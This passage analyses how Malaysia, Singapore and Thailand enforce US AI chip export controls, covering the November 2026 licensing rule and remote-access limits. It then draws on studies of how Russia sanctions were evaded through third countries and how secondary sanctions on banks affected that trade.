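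Pursuing smugglers can drive away some of those Chinese customers, even though most of them rent computing power and have smuggled nothing. Inspectors who ask where the servers are will soon ask who is using them, and some tenants would rather go elsewhere than answer. Enforcement also takes up the time of customs officers and police, and may annoy the Chinese government.

In return, the host hopes to keep its access to American chips. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that the November 2026 US rule could, at worst, take 0.19 percentage points off the country's growth in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That estimate assumes that data centres are disrupted for six months and a quarter of ongoing construction is postponed.

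### Malaysia's export permits

In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or ship them through the country. The trade ministry promised "strict legal action" against anyone who evaded export controls, according to The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*. The chips were not on Malaysia's list of strategic goods, so the ministry relied on a catch-all section of the Strategic Trade Act 2010. Under that section, a trader who knows or reasonably suspects that an unlisted item will be misused must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping it.

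Lawyers have questioned, with some reason, how far this rule reaches. The Act's catch-all section concerns "restricted activity", which the Act defines in terms of weapons of mass destruction. A company in Shenzhen that wants servers for a chatbot does not obviously fit that definition, so a trader charged with supplying it without a permit could argue in court that the section does not apply. Adding the chips to the strategic list would remove most of the doubt. The 30-day notice is also weak because it relies on traders to report their own suspicious shipments.

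Malaysia also lacks a record of which AI chips should be in the country. It requires no licence to import them and does not make data centres disclose their users. On 18 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he had yet to see documents showing that any data-centre tenant had re-exported chips, and that investigators would check shipping manifests with customs, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. But manifests show only what exporters declared. The servers that Malaysian customs seized the month before had allegedly been declared as electronic components, so a search of the paperwork for chips would have missed them.

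Malaysian officials have mostly waited for a foreign government to act first. On 10 November Johari said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later his ministry said this did not mean it had cleared the company. After the United States listed Megaspeed and six related companies, the ministry arranged for data-centre operators to be told not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven. This suggests that Commerce's long delay in listing Megaspeed also delayed action in Malaysia, although a private American request might have been enough to prompt it.

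### Singapore's fraud cases

Singapore has gone furthest in prosecuting suspected diversion, and its prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone broke American law. The Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam* (2025) explains that a false statement made in Singapore about the servers' final destination can be fraud under the Penal Code, with a sentence of up to 20 years. Police acted on an anonymous tip, which the minister said did not come from any government.

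The main case concerns the Aperia Group, a former Nvidia partner. Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 three of its executives told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers the executives were buying, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that Singapore had charged five people and six companies by mid-November 2026. Two of the companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions, for more than $100 million. They are due back in court on 4 January 2027. The cases are still pending nearly two years after the first charges, and the group's former chief executive, Alan Wei, and the Aperia companies are contesting every charge.

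The 917 servers cost about $110,000 on average, far less than the $450,000 used earlier as the price of a new eight-chip machine, so many may have held older chips, fewer chips or no restricted chips. The police say only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips.

A local prosecution can reach assets that BIS cannot. Police have blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million ($43 million), which Wei allegedly bought with more than S$38 million in criminal proceeds. The two companies that acquired servers from Aperia could be fined twice the proceeds, the same multiple that caps BIS's civil fines. In the earlier example, a shell company with only $5 million to lose beyond its profit would be deterred only by a 50 per cent chance of punishment. If a court can also take the owner's house, the penalty rises back towards $20 million, and the chance of punishment needed to deter the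 company falls towards 20 per cent.

Wei's lawyers have asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account, according to The Straits Times. Defendants rarely cite changes in the rules. But the alleged offences were over by February 2025, before the waiver of the AI Diffusion Rule, and a change in the rules does little to excuse giving a supplier false information.

The Megaspeed investigation has been harder. If Aperia sold its servers to other companies, sales records may be enough to show that it was not the end user. In the Megaspeed case, the police needed foreign records to find out whether servers had left Malaysia. In February 2026 they concluded that they had insufficient evidence that its former chief executive, Alice Huang, had committed offences over the declarations, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*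 (2026). They returned her passport, gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company and barred her from re-entering Singapore. Investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue, but none of the six has been in Singapore since the investigations began.

Singapore says the United States contributed to the problem. The home affairs ministry described Super Micro's cooperation as limited and said the police had asked the Justice Department and the FBI several times since September 2025 for help with the company, with little result. It also said it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on the day of BIS's inspection in June 2025. The Justice Department was preparing its own case against Super Micro's co-founder, so it may have had good reasons to withhold evidence. But withholding it weakened a prosecution in a country whose help the United States needed.

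Requests to Malaysia also seem not to have arrived. Singapore said it had asked the servers' "destination jurisdictions" for information, but Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said on 13 November that his country had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States. Both statements could be true if the police had asked informally.

Customs officers in Singapore can do little about most of this trade because the goods go straight from the factory to other countries. Singapore can punish the people who sign the paperwork, but it has to rely on others to find the servers. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's reported revenue from chip sales, but companies there use only about 1 per cent of the chips, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

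### Thailand after the alleged Bangkok diversion

OBON, the alleged Bangkok buyer in the Super Micro case, has links to Thailand's national AI initiative, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. Bloomberg also reported that some of the servers went to Alibaba, which denies any dealings with OBON or Super Micro. SiamAI, another Bangkok company accused of getting around the controls, says it has never exported AI servers to China (Reuters' *Thailand's SiamAI denies exporting US AI servers to China*). A government that has promoted a company as part of its AI plans faces an awkward choice about whether to act against it when foreign prosecutors describe it as a front.

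The official response in May 2026 came from Thailand's Board of Investment, which grants tax breaks to investors. The Nation Thailand's *Thailand Crackdown* reports that the board would work with customs towards "100% oversight" of electronics imports and exports, and would withdraw incentives from firms that misstated the origin of their goods. The board also stopped offering incentives to businesses that only assemble imported parts for re-export.

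These measures are better suited to catching companies that pass off Chinese products as Thai, usually to avoid tariffs, than to stopping chip diversion. A broker who repackages American-designed servers and sends them to China does not need to claim that they are Thai, so the broker could avoid checks on whether goods have undergone enough manufacturing in Thailand. The broker may also never have applied for a tax break. Fuller customs checks could catch the broker if officers open the boxes. The board named no suspects and said Thailand had to "maintain neutrality" between the United States and China.

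| | Malaysia | Singapore | Thailand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main tool | Export permit for US AI chips | Fraud and money-laundering law | Customs checks and loss of tax breaks |
| Action by early December 2026 | Servers seized in June and October 2026 | Five people and six companies charged | Stricter screening announced |
| Main weakness | No record of imports or users | Little information from abroad | Aimed mostly at false claims of origin |

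### The November 2026 rule

The US rule of 19 November 2026 requires a licence before chips are delivered to most buyers in these countries. Controls previously relied on checks after delivery. The rule also covers the chips once they are in a data centre, including who rents them.

| Control | Where it applies | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to send advanced chips | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Recipients with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent, if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports |
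| Licence to send advanced chips | United Arab Emirates | Transactions involving only preapproved entities |
| Licence for data centres that give Chinese companies large remote access | Everywhere outside the United States | Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems |

The table is based on Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and WilmerHale. The data-centre control covers customers from Macau and all countries under a US arms embargo, but only China matters commercially. American-owned data centres don't need the country licence, but this control still applies to them.

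The threshold for "large" is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power introduced earlier. An H100 scores 15,832, so

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96.

A data centre that rents 757 H100s to Chinese companies stays just below the limit, at 11,984,824 TPP, but one more chip would exceed it. The newer B300 scores about 54,000 TPP, so 223 chips would exceed the limit, and 28 eight-chip servers would be too many. The total covers all Chinese customers and combines separate sites if they are networked to work as one. If each of INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia were equivalent to a B200, they would total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the limit.

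The rule also makes it riskier for sellers to avoid asking questions. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Malaysian law does not require operators to identify their users, but an operator that wants American chips will now have to tell its supplier who they are. In effect, BIS is using sales contracts to do some of the host government's work.

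### Whether the old rule already covered renting

BIS says much of this renting was always illegal. The 2023 rule required a licence for chips sent "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent. In BIS's view, those words cover chips that a Malaysian company installs for a Chinese customer, if that customer has remote use of more than 50 per cent of the data centre's computing power. BIS has told companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

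The two tests can produce different results. If a data centre has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 to one Chinese company, it fails the 50 per cent test but stays under the new threshold. If it has 10,000 and rents 1,000 to Chinese customers, the new control applies but the old one does not, even as BIS reads it.

Law firms have questioned BIS's reading. National Law Review calls it retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past arrangements contestable. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed the legislation, and that the bill has not become law.

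BIS has a better case on the wording than this history suggests. Its old advice was that renting out computing power is a service, not an export, but the earlier shipment of the chips to the data centre could still have needed a licence because of who would use them. Nvidia's contracts also lend BIS some support. They limit its cloud partners' Chinese business to 49 per cent of services, just under BIS's threshold, although Nvidia may have had other reasons for choosing that number.

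The dispute makes the risk of punishment harder to judge, whichever side is right. If BIS now pursues operators over rentals in 2024, it will be punishing conduct that most of the industry, and apparently some of its own staff, thought was legal. If it leaves them alone, it will have announced another rule that it does not enforce. Operators with Chinese tenants cannot tell which to expect, and the first to confess will risk punishment before the others know how BIS will respond.

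### More consistent enforcement, or a new route

In the five countries, licensing should make enforcement more even. Every buyer without an American parent now faces the same requirement, and BIS can examine an application before the servers leave. It will also have a list of what it approved for each site, which its inspectors previously lacked. How much this helps depends on the vetting. BIS reviews these applications case by case, but reporters found empty offices behind some H200 applications, which gives reason to doubt the vetting. A refused broker also loses little and can apply again under another name.

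The exception for American companies is reasonable on enforcement grounds, because a large American cloud company has assets and staff within reach of US courts. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) notes that in the Thai market it may also give those companies a commercial advantage over local rivals. But several alleged smuggling schemes ran through small companies in Texas, Florida and California. A broker could try to set up an American shell company as the parent of a Malaysian one and buy chips without a licence. BIS might notice this from the monthly reports if its staff read them and checked when the parent company was formed.

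Brokers can also move to countries outside the five, such as the Philippines or India, just as they left the riskier hub in the earlier example. BIS has said it may add more countries to the list, which should discourage anyone from building a data centre in an unlisted country to avoid the rules. It will discourage smugglers less, because they need only a local company and a warehouse and can leave before the list changes.

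Vietnam offers a partial test of whether licensing prevents diversion. The 2023 rule already required a licence to send advanced chips there, yet some of the shipments that C4ADS traced between 2023 and 2025 passed through Vietnam, so a licence requirement evidently does not stop all diversion through a country. The largest alleged schemes, worth billions of dollars, went through Thailand and Malaysia, where buyers needed no licence in practice. One would expect this pattern if licensing deters large orders but not small ones. However, Malaysia's data-centre boom also made huge orders more plausible there than they would have been in Vietnam, so the comparison can't show whether licensing explains the difference.

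Renting is harder to shift to another country than smuggling, because the data-centre control applies everywhere outside the United States. Chinese customers can still avoid it by renting inside the United States or by spreading their business over many unconnected sites. Ten separate data centres could each rent out 750 H100s without a licence, for a total of 7,500. Chips scattered like this would be of little use for training one large model, which needs fast links between them, but they could run finished models for users quite well.

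### How hosts and companies have reacted

All three governments responded mildly. Malaysia's second finance minister said "we will comply", and Johari said that anyone who wanted American chips had to follow American rules. He also asked Washington to vet buyers itself and tell Malaysia which companies were bringing chips in. Wong offered to help US officials with checks in Singapore. Thailand's commerce ministry stressed that the rule was not a ban and that only 0.7 per cent of the country's chip imports come from the United States, according to the Thai business newspaper Bangkokbiznews (2026). The rule also covers American-designed chips that arrive from Taiwan, so that figure understates the share of imports it could affect. China condemned the rule and hinted at retaliation, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*.

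Companies moved faster than governments. Nvidia told Dell and Supermicro to suspend deliveries to the region, according to Thailand Business News' *Nvidia Freezes AI Server Deliveries to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries* (2026). Including the server makers matters because Megaspeed had kept importing Nvidia hardware for months after Nvidia decided not to sell to it. In Malaysia, banking executives told The Straits Times that about half of financing deals for planned data centres had stalled even before the rule came out. One said that no lender would finance a company once the United States had opened an investigation into it. Losing access to credit may hurt a data-centre operator with loans to renew more than a fine would.

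### Why waivers in Washington matter to a host

A host that polices American controls takes on the burden of another country's policy, and its reward is better treatment than it would otherwise get. CIMB's worst case of 0.19 percentage points would be about RM4 billion in an economy that produces roughly RM2 trillion a year. If Malaysia thinks the chance of Washington imposing restrictions is 60 per cent under lax enforcement and 10 per cent under strict enforcement, being strict lowers the chance by 50 percentage points, which is worth RM2 billion. If a series of waivers convinces Malaysian officials that a lax host faces only a 20 per cent chance, the value falls to RM0.4 billion, which might not cover the lost business and the trouble with Beijing.

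Licensed sales to China make it politically hard to ask Malaysian customs to spend money keeping H200s out of the country, because Washington is approving hundreds of thousands of them for a 25 per cent fee. A vetted buyer is different from a smuggler's customer, but a minister would have to explain the difference to voters and Chinese investors.

The timing of Malaysia's rule counts against a simple version of this argument. Malaysia introduced export permits in July 2025, two months after Commerce waived the AI Diffusion Rule and the same month Nvidia said H20 sales would resume. Singapore kept adding charges throughout the pause in Entity List additions. Hosts evidently have their own reasons to act, such as their reputation with investors, and Malaysia may have hoped to avoid a country licence like the one that came in November 2026.

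If so, it failed, and that may discourage hosts more than the waivers did. Singapore had prosecuted people, Malaysia had seized servers and Thailand had announced stricter screening, but all three received the same licence requirement. In the example, if Washington is 60 per cent likely to impose restrictions whether a host is strict or lax, Malaysia gains nothing by enforcing. BIS could reply that it based the requirement on the risk of diversion, which remained high in all three countries, rather than on their efforts. But the exception for preapproved entities in the UAE shows that BIS can draw finer distinctions. Singapore is already seeking something similar. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, met BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, on 17 November, and the two sides agreed to work on "trusted access" to American technology for users in Singapore.

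## Evidence from export controls and secondary sanctions on Russia

The chip controls are only four years old, and a few large schemes dominate the estimates of smuggling. Sanctions on Russia are much easier to study because they ban thousands of products, started suddenly in February 2022, and can be compared with monthly trade records from dozens of countries. Enforcement also changed at known dates. In December 2023 the United States threatened foreign banks with secondary sanctions, which are penalties on foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned party. For much of 2025 it added few Russian targets. If evasion responds to enforcement, it should have fallen after the threat and risen during the lull.

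### How banned goods reached Russia

Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Trade Sanctions* that Western countries banned exports that had made up 36 per cent of Russia's imports by value before the war. Traders soon found other routes. Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan belong to a customs union with Russia, so a Kyrgyz company could import a German machine and send it on with few border checks. Some machines never reached Kyrgyzstan. Lorries from Europe to Central Asia can cross Russia, and a driver could unload there. The machine would then appear in German export records but not in Kyrgyz import records.

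Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia* argues that the boom in exports to Central Asia and the Caucasus was too large to be explained by local demand. *The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023) tests whether sanctions caused the boom, using monthly exports from the EU and the UK from January 2017 to December 2022. It compares exports before the sanctions with those after, exports to Russia and its neighbours with those to the rest of the world, and exports of sanctioned goods with those of other goods.

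Suppose exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia rise by 60 per cent and exports of other goods there rise by 25 per cent, while both grow at the same rate elsewhere. Dividing 1.60 by 1.25 gives 1.28, so exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia rose by 28 per cent relative to other goods. A general boom in Armenia cannot explain this extra growth, because it would have raised both kinds of trade.

By this method, European exports of sanctioned goods to Russia were about 80 per cent lower than the trend in other goods implied, and exports of those goods to the three neighbours were about 30 per cent higher. Sanctioned and other goods had followed similar trends before March 2022. New supply routes took two to four months to emerge. In the AI chip cases with known dates, charges came seven to 29 months after the conduct, which is long enough for a smuggler working at that speed to open several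 new routes.

Trade through the three neighbours nevertheless replaced little of what Russia had lost. Exports of sanctioned goods to them from the EU, the UK and the United States rose by $4.3 billion between March and December 2022, less than 10 per cent of the fall in direct exports to Russia. The share was much higher for some products. European exports of portable computers to the three countries rose by $115 million, more than twice the $49 million fall in direct exports to Russia.

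The economists' update, *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024), added data for 2023 and found that about half of the abnormal exports to the three countries never appeared in their import records. For one category of vehicle parts, the imports recorded by Armenia and Kyrgyzstan fell from between 89 and 110 per cent of the exports recorded by European countries to 30 per cent in 2022. A further version, *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2025), again found that these routes offset less than 10 per cent of the sanctions' impact.

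### How much Russia still obtained

Most of the replacement goods came through China. Elina Ribakova of the Kyiv School of Economics told a US congressional commission that mainland China and Hong Kong were involved in 90 per cent of Russia's 2023 imports of "common high priority" goods, the 50 categories that matter most for weapons, including chips, radio parts, bearings and machine tools (Ribakova, 2025, *Export Controls and Technology Transfer*). Goods made in China by Chinese companies accounted for 49 per cent of the imports. Another 18 per cent were Western products made outside China but shipped or sold from there, and 16 per cent were Western companies' products made in Chinese factories. In all, 42 per cent of the imports had got around Western controls. Better enforcement of Western rules could do little to stop most of the rest.

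Egorov and colleagues measured the overall effect using Russian customs records, which show both where a product was made and where it was shipped from. Imports of sanctioned goods from the countries that had banned them fell by 55 per cent relative to other goods. Imports of the same products from friendlier countries, such as China and Turkey, rose by nearly 150 per cent. Rerouting accounted for almost all of that rise, and about two-thirds of it was goods made in the sanctioning countries. Total imports of sanctioned products fell by 27 per cent through 2023, so rerouting offset about half of the direct loss.

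Other studies disagree about how far Russia's imports recovered.

| Source | Goods | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Chupilkin and colleagues | Sanctioned goods sent through three neighbours | Offset less than 10% of the lost direct exports |
| Egorov and colleagues | Sanctioned products from all countries | Down 27% relative to other products, through 2023 |
| *Using the financial system to enforce export controls* | "Battlefield goods" | Close to pre-invasion levels by early 2024 |
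| CSIS | "Sensitive items" | Largely recovered within a year |
| Risinger and colleagues | 50 high-priority categories | Down by more than half for an extended period |

*Using the financial system to enforce export controls* (2024) is a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, and *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem* is from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The last row comes from the Kyiv School of Economics' research arm, the KSE Institute, which began a regular tracker in 2026 (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026, *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*).

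The data differ as well as the lists of goods. Complete Russian customs records are not available after 2023, so the tracker relies on the exports that Russia's trading partners report. Those partners have a reason to hide sensitive sales, and Risinger and colleagues acknowledge that older Russian records suggest substantial under-reporting, especially by China and Hong Kong. Under-reporting makes Russia's imports look smaller than they are, but higher prices have the opposite effect because the value of imports then overstates the quantity. If the value halves while prices rise by 50 per cent, the quantity falls by two-thirds.

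The 27 per cent estimate is probably the most reliable, because it uses Russian records from years when they were more complete and compares sanctioned products with unsanctioned ones. But its data end in December 2023, just as the United States threatened the banks with secondary sanctions.

Integrated circuits were among the hardest goods for Russia to replace. In 2021 it bought about $20 million worth a month from the Netherlands. That December it bought $63 million worth, apparently to build up stocks before the invasion. Hong Kong then became the largest supplier, but its sales hardly made up for the lost Dutch sales alone. Some of the chips from Hong Kong were probably Western ones that traders had re-exported at a markup.

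### The threat to foreign banks

President Biden signed Executive Order 14114 on 22 December 2023. It authorised the Treasury to sanction a foreign bank for a significant transaction that helped Russia's military-industrial base, even if the bank helped unknowingly, according to Akin's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024). The Treasury could restrict the bank's access to the American financial system, which large banks need to make payments in dollars.

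The threat of secondary sanctions on banks also affected exporters, who rely on banks to get paid. A Russian factory that orders a Chinese lathe usually sends the money through a Russian bank to a Chinese one. If the Chinese bank refuses the payment, the exporter has little reason to ship the lathe. The Treasury doesn't have to find the exporter, because one bank that fears sanctions can refuse payments to hundreds of customers.

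Large banks had far more to lose than traders did. Suppose a bank earns $10,000 for handling a payment and would lose American business worth $1 billion if the Treasury punished it. By the earlier break-even formula, it should refuse any payment with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of bringing that penalty. The same threat hardly affects a small bank with no American business to lose.

Chinese banks reacted to the threat of US sanctions within weeks. The Moscow Times' *Despite Putin's Boasts, US Sanctions Threat Cuts Vital Chinese Exports to Russia* (2024) describes a businessman in Izhevsk, a Russian arms-making city, who was buying machine-tool equipment from China. In December his Chinese bank said it would stop payments for a list of sanctioned goods, and several weeks later it cancelled all settlements with Russia, whatever the product or currency. By May, three of China's largest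 state banks were reportedly refusing payments from sanctioned Russian firms, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 20/2024* (2024), a bulletin from the Bank of Finland's research institute. Banks demanded extensive documentation from both buyer and seller, which caused long delays.

The problem spread well beyond military goods. Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński, in *Russia's weak spot*, a study for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, report that importers of cars, clothing and Indian steel had some of the most serious difficulties. The order did not explicitly target energy, but it also complicated Turkish payments for Russian oil, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. The words "knowingly or unknowingly" made this over-compliance sensible for a bank that could not be sure what its customers were selling.

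There is some evidence that banks discouraged evasion even before the order. Exporters usually sell some goods with a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay once the seller presents the right documents. Banks have to check both parties before issuing or confirming one. Chupilkin and colleagues found that rerouting through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan was much weaker for these goods than for goods that rarely need a letter of credit.

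### What happened to trade in each country

Exports to Russia changed in quite different ways after the order.

| Exporter | Change in exports to Russia | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Fell by a third, to $2.1 billion | First quarter of 2024 |
| China | Fell by more than 10%, then recovered to 10% above the previous year | March and April, then August 2024 |
| Armenia and Kazakhstan | Fell by about 20% | January to July 2024 |
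| Georgia, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan | Rose from a low base | First half of 2024 |
| India (electronics, navigation equipment and cameras on the priority list) | Fell from $137 million a month to $7 million | August to September 2024 |
| Malaysia (priority goods) | Fell from $20 million a month to under $1 million | August 2024 to most of 2025 |

The first row comes from a Financial Times report summarised in Mind.ua's *Threat of secondary US sanctions cuts off Russia's foreign trade*, the next three from Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński, and the last two from Risinger and colleagues.

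The fall in Turkey's exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, seems to have been a real reduction in supply through that part of the region. These exports fell by 40 per cent to $93 million. That figure includes sales to Russia's neighbours, so Turkish traders had not simply switched to selling through Kazakhstan, Azerbaijan and Georgia.

India is the most striking case. In 2023 it sold Russia $1 million to $10 million of these electronic goods a month, but sales reached $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August. In July the US Deputy Treasury Secretary, Wally Adeyemo, reportedly wrote to the Indian Banks' Association to warn against financing such trade. By September sales had fallen by 95 per cent. The timing fits a warning that took a few weeks to reach exporters with orders already under way. But a few large orders could also have produced the August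 peak, and Risinger and colleagues think Russian and Indian efforts to balance their growing trade played a smaller part.

Some of India's trade could have moved elsewhere. Thailand's sales of priority goods reached a record $32 million in February 2025, the last month it has reported. Even if all of that had replaced Indian goods, it would have covered only a quarter of the monthly fall. Thailand also stood out mainly as a supplier of mechanical parts such as bearings, not electronics. China could have supplied the rest, and the increase would have been hard to see in its far larger trade.

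### Whether the effect lasted

The fall in China's total trade with Russia lasted only a few months. Smaller Chinese banks near the Russian border took over some payments from the large state banks, but lacked the staff and systems to handle them all. Russian companies opened subsidiaries with foreign bank accounts or paid through intermediaries with no formal link to Russia. Some used cash, gold or cryptocurrency, and a few tried barter. About 200 smaller Russian banks remained connected to SWIFT, the messaging network for international payments, according to Free Russia Foundation's *The Evolution of the US Russia Sanctions Regime*.

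The United States responded by closing some of these channels. In June 2024 it sanctioned the Shanghai branch of VTB, a Russian state bank that had been key to payments between Russia and China, and Chinese state institutions stopped working with it. By late August, banks in the United Arab Emirates were rejecting yuan payments for Chinese electronics when the final customer was Russian. Even so, Russia's imports in the first eight months of 2024 totalled $187 billion, only about 8 per cent less than a year earlier.

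The threat may have reduced trade in sensitive goods for longer than trade in general. Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński suggest that it reduced Chinese sales of large trucks, excavators and lathes. Malaysia's sales of priority goods had still not recovered a year after they collapsed. One plausible reason for the difference between Malaysia and China is that Malaysian exporters had fewer banks willing to risk losing their American business, while Chinese exporters had a border with Russia thousands of miles long and banks that already served the trade across it.

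CSIS judges the campaign as a whole less favourably, concluding that secondary sanctions mostly moved the trade from one country to another. It found that exports of sensitive goods through third countries did decline, but the timing matched particular US sanctions only loosely. Turkish sales fell through 2023 and 2024, while sales from India, and later from other countries, grew.

I think that goes slightly too far, because in the Indian and Malaysian figures the known replacements were much smaller than the losses. But rerouting through Kazakhstan could account for some of the missing trade. B4Ukraine, a coalition of campaign groups, points out that Chinese exports to Kazakhstan surged after direct sales to Russia levelled off in 2023, and asks whether the risk of secondary sanctions pushed trade onto that route. This is hard to check because Kazakhstan has published no recent figures for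 its exports of priority goods to Russia.

*To Comply or Not to Comply*, a study of firms in neutral countries, found that firms selling more to sanctioning countries complied more, while other local firms increased their sales of sanctioned goods to Russia. The threat of losing access to Western markets therefore works best on companies that already have it, and lets companies without it take over some of the sales to Russia.

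### What Russia paid

Prices are another measure of how hard evasion became. *From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025) found that sanctions had raised Russia's import prices, often drastically, even for goods from countries that had not joined the sanctions. *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (The Moscow Times, 2025) reports that Chinese exporters raised the prices of controlled goods for Russia by an average of 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for similar goods sent elsewhere. Turkish exporters charged Russia 25 to 55 per cent more for sanctioned goods than other customers, according to Fortune (2025).

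Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) give a much larger figure in the second edition of the KSE Institute's *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*. They estimate that by 2025 Russia paid China about four times what China's other customers paid for priority goods, a premium of about 300 per cent. The premium over world prices on Russia's imports from all suppliers was below 50 per cent for most of the war. These figures depend heavily on how researchers combine different products and treat outliers. Russia may also have bought better versions of the same type of product, which would raise the average price without any extra markup.

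The premium doubled in 2023, when China began selling Russia far more of these goods, and then rose gradually as Russia came to depend on Chinese suppliers. It did not jump after Executive Order 14114. Market power explains that pattern better than a sudden rise in the risk of punishment. However, customs prices may not include the fees that Russian importers paid to agents who found a willing bank. If the order mainly raised those fees, evasion could have become more expensive without any change in the recorded price.

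### The lull of 2025

The Biden administration imposed a last round of sanctions in January 2025, and the United States then added few new Russian targets until October. Sanction Scanner's *Russia Sanctions 2026* (2026), a guide from a compliance-software company, calls the Russia programme the most erratic that the Treasury's sanctions office runs. The Commerce Department later paused additions to its Entity List in a similar way.

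If the lull encouraged evasion, more priority goods should have passed through third countries from the spring of 2025. One study, by the Center for Global Civic and Political Strategies in Washington, suggests that they did, as it found that shipments from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan rose in 2025. Odessa Journal describes a significant increase in priority goods such as capacitors and machine tools, while The Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia's Wartime Trade* reports only that flows of "some" of these goods increased. BOFIT's *While China's car exports to Russia collapse, other exports continue to grow* (2025) reports that China's non-vehicle exports to Russia also grew by 4 per cent in the first half of the year, led by machinery.

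Other figures show no such response. Malaysia's sales stayed below $1 million in most months of 2025, and China's premium remained high. However, Risinger and Hilgenstock found that the premium Russia paid to all its suppliers seemed to have fallen in recent months. This would be expected if evasion had become safer, but they say the finding needs further investigation.

Two falls in trade had little to do with American enforcement. China's total exports to Russia dropped by 9 per cent in the first half of 2025, mainly because Russia had raised its fees on imported cars. Russia's official "parallel imports", branded goods imported without the trademark owner's consent, fell by 45 per cent to $20.9 billion in the first 11 months of 2025. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Market Loses Nearly Half of Imported Parallel Goods in 2025* attributes this to tighter Russian rules. Anyone looking only at these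 totals might wrongly conclude that more effective sanctions had reduced evasion.

The lull is also a weak test because much of the pressure continued. The United States stopped adding sanctions under its main Russia programme, but it did not lift all of the more than 6,000 it had already imposed. Banks had already changed their procedures, and Executive Order 14114 remained in force. Other governments kept adding sanctions, although KSE Institute's *Sanctions and the Russian Economy* (2026) notes that those imposed in 2025 focused mainly on oil and gas earnings.

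An old list gradually loses its value as traders set up new companies. If a tenth of the trade still covered by the list moved to unlisted companies each month, the list would cover 39 per cent of the original trade after nine months without additions (0.9 raised to the power nine). The effect of a lull could therefore appear late and continue after new sanctions begin. This may be one reason the 2025 data show so little.

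### The sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil

On 22 October 2025 the United States sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies, and gave buyers until 21 November to wind down their dealings. Although these sanctions targeted Russia's exports rather than its imports, foreign buyers faced much the same choice as foreign banks had in 2024. The Indian company Reliance announced in November that one of its refineries at Jamnagar would stop taking Russian crude, according to S&P Global (2026).

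Russia's seaborne oil exports fell by 7.2 per cent in November, and its oil export revenue fell by about $1.9 billion to $11 billion, the lowest since the war began (Dodonov, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2025, *Russian Oil Tracker*). In December the volume rose by 15 per cent, to about 7 per cent above October's level, yet revenue recovered only to $11.4 billion, 12 per cent below October's. Dodonov and colleagues attribute the difference to much lower prices. A fall in the world price may explain some of the drop in prices, and buyers demanding a bigger discount for the risk may explain the rest.

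By July 2026 crude exports were close to a record 4.2 million barrels a day, and monthly revenue from crude and refined products was $13.8 billion. Attacks on Russian refineries had left more crude to export, as Dodonov and colleagues explain, and Washington had temporarily relaxed its restrictions during the conflict with Iran, so the high exports are not proof that buyers had learned to evade the sanctions. The clearest effect of the October sanctions is therefore the short-term one. Buyers held back for about a month, and Russia then sold more oil for less money.

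### EU measures against circumvention

The EU focused more on rules for its own exporters. In February 2023 it banned the transit of dual-use goods through Russia, and in June it extended the ban to goods that could strengthen Russian industry. It also gave itself the power to stop sales of particular goods to an entire third country, and later required exporters of the most sensitive goods to include a ban on re-export to Russia in their contracts.

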